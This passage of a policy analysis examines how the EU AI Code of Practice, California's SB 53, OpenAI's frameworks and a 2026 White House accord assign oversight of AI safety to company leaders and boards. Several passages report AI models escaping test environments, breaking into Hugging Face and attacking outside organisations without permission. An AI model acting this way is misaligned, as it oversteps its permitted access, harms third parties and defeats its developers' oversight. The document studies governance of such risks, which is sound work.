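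Earlier codes, such as the Seoul pledge and Nike's supplier code, were much vaguer about leaders or left them out. The rule separating the monitoring executive from research and products is particularly useful. Meta's chief AI officer is in charge of both safeguards and releases, an arrangement that would probably not qualify for the presumption unless another senior executive did the monitoring. Signatories must also guard against insider threats, which the code defines to include hostile acts by senior management. Anthropic only recommends that the industry adopt that kind of protection.

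Commitment 8 still leaves open who makes the most important decision, whether to release a model. The committee oversees the company's "processes and measures", but the commitment doesn't give it a vote on release. A framework or model report counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so OpenAI can sign the code and leave the final decision to Sam Altman. The commitment also doesn't require the committee's members to be independent of the chief executive. A controlling owner who holds no post in the company has no duties under the commitment, although he can replace the directors who have them.

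### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission's current list has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some small companies have dropped off the list and others have joined it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on it.

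xAI signed only the safety chapter. In a statement reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the rules would harm innovation, and it objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The chapter xAI accepted is the one that gives duties to leaders, yet the framework it published weeks later set up no oversight body.

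Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. He had a point about Commitment 8. The code bases it on Article 55, which requires companies to assess and reduce risks but not to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. However, the code is optional so that companies can meet the Act's requirements in other ways, and Meta is free to argue that its own chain of command does so.

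Meta's refusal to sign changed how it must prove that it meets its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves. A company outside the code must report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. Signing is less voluntary than joining the Seoul pledge was, but Meta has kept its models on the European market without signing.

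### Enforcement in Europe

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical discussions as its first choice and these powers as a fallback.

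The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

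The first hard cases arose from two incidents that summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a Claude model under test at Anthropic reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

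On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Accounts of the Commission's questions mention security, monitoring and risk assessment, but not which executives or directors made the decisions that preceded the attacks.

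The companies may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply, because it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that legal experts doubted whether it covered incidents during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act would apply to an unreleased model only after something had gone wrong.

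Signatories of the code promised more than that, committing to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaking the Act. If a court decided that the Act didn't cover testing, this part of the code might bind signatories no more firmly than the Seoul pledge did.

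The AI Office also has few people for the job. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers argue that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. The Commission also faces political pressure. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

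### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. These thresholds would be much harder for a company to dispute than the Seoul pledge's definition of frontier AI.

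The law puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, whereas a dominant firm can escape a voluntary code by refusing to join. But a smaller company with a dangerous model has fewer duties, and a company that builds such a model with less computing power may have none. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's copy, acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

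A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the dangers of using models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

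SB 53 is much weaker than the EU code on leaders' responsibilities. It requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its processes. But it doesn't mention a board committee, a risk officer or the person who approves releases, so a company could give every decision to its chief executive and still comply.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is also limited to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, where a model gave expert help with weapons, committed a serious crime without human supervision or evaded control. It excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a company's framework need not address the dangers of lawful military use. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of the listed types involve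 death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

California's law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. It could still matter a good deal for chief executives, who make many of their companies' public claims about safety.

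The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with any officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing.

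Outside evaluators are not on the list of people staff can safely tell, so these provisions might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, even if their account of the dispute over METR is right.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Violations include failing to comply with the company's own framework, which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

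### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document serves as the framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of the framework that signatories of the EU code must write.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Not tied to a legal computing threshold | Models that meet the Californian or European definition |
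| Severe harm | Death or grave injury to thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | The same risks, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Models used inside OpenAI | Safeguards during development for the most dangerous class | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
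| If safeguards are inadequate | Halt further development of a Critical model | Do not deploy the model |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm and applies at a much lower level of damage. Some of the added coverage is thin. For example, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The document is also narrower on internal use than SB 53, which covers how companies manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives evading oversight as one example. OpenAI could reply that the Preparedness Framework covers the rest.

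The section on responsibility takes up less than a page. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. The section names no risk committee, independent risk executive or head of audit. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the EU code, has separate parts on defining responsibilities, allocating resources and risk culture.

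The Irish board may be able to keep a dangerous model off the European market. But the Irish subsidiary did not make the training and testing decisions that preceded the Hugging Face attack, and a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors. The arrangement helps enforcement by giving the AI Office a legally responsible company inside the EU, but the named overseers have little obvious power over Altman.

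### Whether companies promised less

The EU code gives company leaders more specific duties than any earlier AI pledge, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how signatories are run. Google signed the whole code, yet Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still lacks the oversight roles that Commitment 8 describes. Google may not have created these roles for AI risk, or it may have described them only to the AI Office, which receives the full text. The code lets companies publish a summary that leaves the roles out. INPO also kept its ratings secret, but it had hundreds of staff and inspectors inside the nuclear plants. The secrecy of the European frameworks is harder to defend while the AI Office has so few people to check them.

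SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a modest one. OpenAI's legal framework fits that pattern, since it omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development. If OpenAI broke that commitment now, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Preparedness Framework was still part of the framework SB 53 requires. He might have a stronger case under the ban on misleading statements if OpenAI had claimed to be keeping the commitment.

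Other evidence suggests that the law isn't the main cause of weaker promises. Google DeepMind removed the names of its review councils before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic blamed competition and the difficulty of measuring risk when it dropped its promise to pause. A penalty of $1 million is also small beside the cost of pausing a frontier model. OpenAI kept its stricter framework, which contains its strongest promise, and partly halted work on Astra under it in August. However, that framework has less legal force than the company's other document.

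Both regimes could reach company leaders with small amendments. California could require each framework to name the person who approves releases and the body that can overrule them. The EU could require signatories to publish how they have allocated the responsibilities in Commitment 8. Even with these changes, the company would pay any fines, not its chief executive or directors.

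## The White House accord of September 2026: asking boards to oversee AI safety

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The accord calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the controls on its models. Neither the 2023 White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge gave boards any duties, so on paper the accord assigns responsibility at a higher level of the company. But it has no penalties, and the men who signed for Meta and xAI also control the votes that elect their companies' directors.

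### Four layers of controls

The document's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to start using it on the same day. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

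1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
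4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls, receives their reports and those of the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that these rest on the principle that managers should not be the only people to judge whether their own controls work. The clause on hacking has a more recent origin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three signatories had just disclosed such incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

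The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it applies earlier in a model's life than most of the 2023 pledge, which focused on public releases. But it doesn't define "frontier models" or specify whether giving a model to a company's own staff counts as deployment.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly had the idea for the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to the White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent a draft to the other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang and administration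 officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

Constantin (2026) reported in early September, in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, that Zuckerberg had already telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator.

| Company | Who signed | Who can replace the company's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, and in practice the founders for the other three |
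| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Zuckerberg |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Shareholders generally |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | The nonprofit that controls the company |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, founder | Musk |

Sam Altman, who has the final say on OpenAI's releases, was at the company's annual conference in San Francisco. Brockman went to the lunch and signed.

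*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) has 31 names, including government officials. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* names some guests who did not sign, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the important non-signers because both develop their own AI models. Both had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges and published safety frameworks, so they evidently don't object to voluntary commitments as such.

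An executive with a controlling stake drafted the accord and still included a board-level check. This is some evidence that people at the top don't always exempt themselves from the rules they write. But the check would do little to constrain Zuckerberg, because he can replace the directors who carry it out.

### "Should", "will" and "committed"

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, former Treasury official Connor Martin focuses on the accord's verbs. He used to negotiate national security agreements with companies under a law that requires such agreements to be effective and verifiable, and to allow monitoring and enforcement. The accord introduces its four layers with the phrase "we believe each company *should* implement". Martin writes that a government lawyer would immediately strike out "believe" and "should", because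 nobody can prove a company has broken a promise worded that way. He finds "will" only near the end, where the companies promise to hold regular meetings about safety standards.

The closing passage also makes a firmer statement, describing the controls and audits as critical whether or not the law requires them and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never set up a board committee would break this commitment. But the text describes the committee only in outline, so a company could comply by doing very little.

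Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had said the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### What the committee clause leaves open

The clause doesn't explain what makes a committee independent. Stock exchanges define independence by a director's ties to the company, and the board decides whether each director meets the definition. A director can qualify even if he owes his seat to the controlling owner or has been the owner's friend for 20 years. The accord doesn't adopt even this definition. OpenAI's first safety committee included Altman, and the accord's wording doesn't clearly rule out a committee like that, although it would be odd to call one independent.

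The clause also does not give the committee explicit power to stop a release. The committee's job is to oversee, receive reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Read generously, that duty lets the committee hold back a model until the company fixes a dangerous fault. But a chief executive could argue that the committee only has to see that faults are fixed, and that the chief executive decides whether this must happen before launch. California's agreement with OpenAI avoids this dispute by stating that the company's safety committee can halt a release.

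The committee doesn't have to publish anything. According to the accord, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the public has no right to see an auditor's report, the committee's conclusions or its members' names. No government agency receives this information either. INPO also keeps its ratings of nuclear plants secret, but other utilities' chief executives see them.

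It is also unclear which board should form the committee, since xAI belongs to SpaceX and Google belongs to Alphabet. A committee drawn from a subsidiary's board would have little power over the parent company's leaders. The Irish subsidiary that handles OpenAI's duties in Europe has the same limitation.

Finally, a company only has to "designate" a committee. It could give AI safety to an existing one, such as its audit committee, whose agenda is already full of accounts and legal claims. Enron's audit committee spent no more than half an hour on each yearly review of Andrew Fastow's deals.

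### Meta, SpaceX and the exemption for controlled companies

Meta has two classes of shares. Publicly traded shares carry one vote each, and a second class, held mostly by Zuckerberg, carries ten votes each. In 2025 he had roughly 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Outside shareholders regularly support proposals to give every share one vote, but his votes defeat them.

Musk's hold on SpaceX has been even stronger. In the years before SpaceX absorbed xAI, it reported in filings with the US Federal Communications Commission that he held nearly 80% of the votes. The merger will have changed the exact figure.

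Nasdaq, where Meta's shares trade, and the New York Stock Exchange both exempt controlled companies from most of their rules on independent directors. A controlled company can follow these rules voluntarily and later stop, as long as it tells investors. The rules don't apply to companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange.

The exemption has a sensible purpose. The exchanges wrote their independence rules mainly for companies with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom could easily supervise the managers. An owner with most of the votes can supervise them himself and has a large investment to protect. But this reasoning fails when the owner is also the chief executive, because he would supervise himself. It also doesn't cover harm to people outside the company, whose losses the owner doesn't share.

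The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, which the exchange already requires Meta to have, so Meta could satisfy the accord's clause on boards by assigning that committee oversight of AI safety.

Suppose it did so, and an auditor warned the committee about a model Zuckerberg wanted to release the following week. The committee could ask him to wait. If he refused, it could take the matter to the full board, which has the legal authority to overrule a chief executive, though the directors would know that he could vote them out afterwards.

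The committee would still have some influence. A public company must promptly disclose it when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, so Meta could not hide a committee member's resignation in protest. Directors also have a legal duty to respond to signs of wrongdoing. Enron's directors argued that nobody had told them what was going on, but a committee that had received the auditor's report could not use that defense. These pressures work best on directors who care more about their reputations than about keeping their seats.

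### The December deadlines

On 3 December 2026 members of the government's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the accord. The White House announced dates afterwards, and CNA (2026) quotes its statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
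| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The deadlines make the accord much easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a White House deadline. The White House also settled a small uncertainty by listing SpaceX, not xAI, among the companies that attended the meeting.

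The commitment about boards is the weakest of the four. According to the White House, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January. The statement includes the "will" that Martin wanted, but the companies promise only to "aim", so one whose committee doesn't meet can say it tried. The accord asked for a committee that oversees the controls continuously, while the statement mentions one meeting. That meeting may also come too early to be useful. The committee might have to review compliance in the same week the company finishes writing its standards, and an auditor hired at the end of December would have had about a month to examine anything.

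OpenAI and Anthropic have little to do to meet the deadlines. OpenAI already has a board committee on safety and agreements with four outside assessors, and METR's staff work inside Anthropic. Meta, Google and SpaceX have more to do, judging by the gaps in oversight that the Future of Life Institute found in their frameworks in June.

The "Super Intelligence Force", a task force Trump announced on 4 October, may take the matter further. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it together with several other officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it should report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February. The task force will then know which companies met the January date.

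### The argument for a short voluntary text

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomes the accord as a framework that companies and the government can adapt as the technology changes. It likes that companies can choose their own auditors without waiting for a government agency to license any. It expects audits to find faults before they do damage. If something does go wrong, it argues, the records will help a court distinguish a reckless company from one that followed good practice and was unlucky.

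The accord also included companies that had refused to join other schemes. Meta had rejected the European code, and xAI had signed only one chapter of it and does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Both signed the White House text, perhaps because its terms were so loose. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and something "the whole industry could come to". The six companies agreed on it within about a week of the state dinner, whereas a statute can take years. The text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

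Critics doubt that the accord will lead to further progress. Martin argues that it doesn't change what companies earn from moving fast. He says a company will move money, staff and computing power into safety only if it expects the next dollar spent there to return as much as the next dollar spent on a more capable model. He cites Reuters' report that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion as evidence that developers can spend little on anything that doesn't bring in customers. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

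Martin's point about incentives is strong, but it applies to almost any voluntary code, and an outside audit changes incentives somewhat because business customers and insurers can ask to see the result. This depends on the auditor being willing to report bad news about the company that hired it. Some auditors are not, like those who certified Ali Enterprises weeks before the fire there. The Cato Institute treats the companies' freedom to choose their auditors as an advantage, but that freedom also lets them avoid strict ones.

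The Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what would happen if a new laboratory declined to sign, and that smaller developers had no say in a text that may one day govern them. It also objects that the accord doesn't state who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", or what the government may do if they aren't.

### Rivals who agree on safety

The promise to hold regular meetings raises a problem under federal competition law. Courts usually judge technical standards shared by rivals, such as a common method of testing whether a model can hack, by their effect on competition, and many are lawful. An agreement to train smaller models or delay releases would be much riskier, because rivals would be jointly limiting what they produce, as cartels do.

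A safety motive may not protect an industry agreement from antitrust law. The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade members to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer, and the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, because antitrust law does not let an industry defend itself by arguing that competition is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow down on the grounds that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

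Amodei has asked the government to waive these competition-law restrictions so that developers can work together on safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already in talks in September. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord could be read as a signal that federal enforcers would not act against such cooperation, but he finds it unclear whether the president meant that. Such a signal would offer limited protection, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue under federal competition law, and a president can't stop them. Only Congress could give the companies a secure exemption.

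Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is sceptical too. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he has cast doubt on the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking an antitrust exemption so they can agree on limits to development. He has reason to be careful, because the six signatories include the leading American developers, and an agreement among them about the pace of development could also protect them from newer rivals.

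### Broken promises as consumer deception

The accord has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the Cato Institute sees this as the accord's hidden strength. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and doesn't get one may have misled its customers.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission's test requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. The accord's "we believe" and "should" would be poor evidence because they express an opinion. The statement that companies are "committed" to the controls would be better evidence. The December dates would be better still, because a company that announced it had hired an auditor when it hadn't would have made a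 plainly false statement. It would be almost impossible to prove deception by a company that only "aimed" to have its committee meet.

The commission would also have to show that the promise mattered to buyers. A bank choosing a model to handle its customers' data might well care whether anyone had audited the developer, but it would be harder to prove that someone using a free chatbot to plan a holiday cared.

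The FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Under the government's AI plan, the commission is not to burden innovation unduly. Ferguson took a narrow view of its powers in 2024, when he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The commission's position has since moved. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their AI agents do. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), describes an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that could turn their voluntary safety statements into evidence against them.

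CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists Ferguson among the leaders of the task force, which is meant to preserve America's lead in AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. He would have to decide whether to pursue companies whose success the task force is supposed to promote. The Cato Institute worries about the opposite danger, that an administration could punish a company it dislikes with little justification, because nothing in the accord limits what the government may do. It gives the restrictions on Anthropic's models as an example of what that might look like.

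The FTC's case against Facebook, now Meta, shows how far the agency can go. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises. In 2019 the FTC accused it of breaking that order by deceiving users about how much control they had over their data, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and the settlement limited Zuckerberg's power to remove them. He must also regularly certify that the company is complying, and he risks personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

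Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible. In 2023 the commission accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the new order. The committee therefore did not guarantee good behaviour, but it had protections that a safety committee under the accord would not have. The commission could impose them only because Facebook had already broken an earlier order, seven years after accepting it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception and has to settle for an order about its future conduct.
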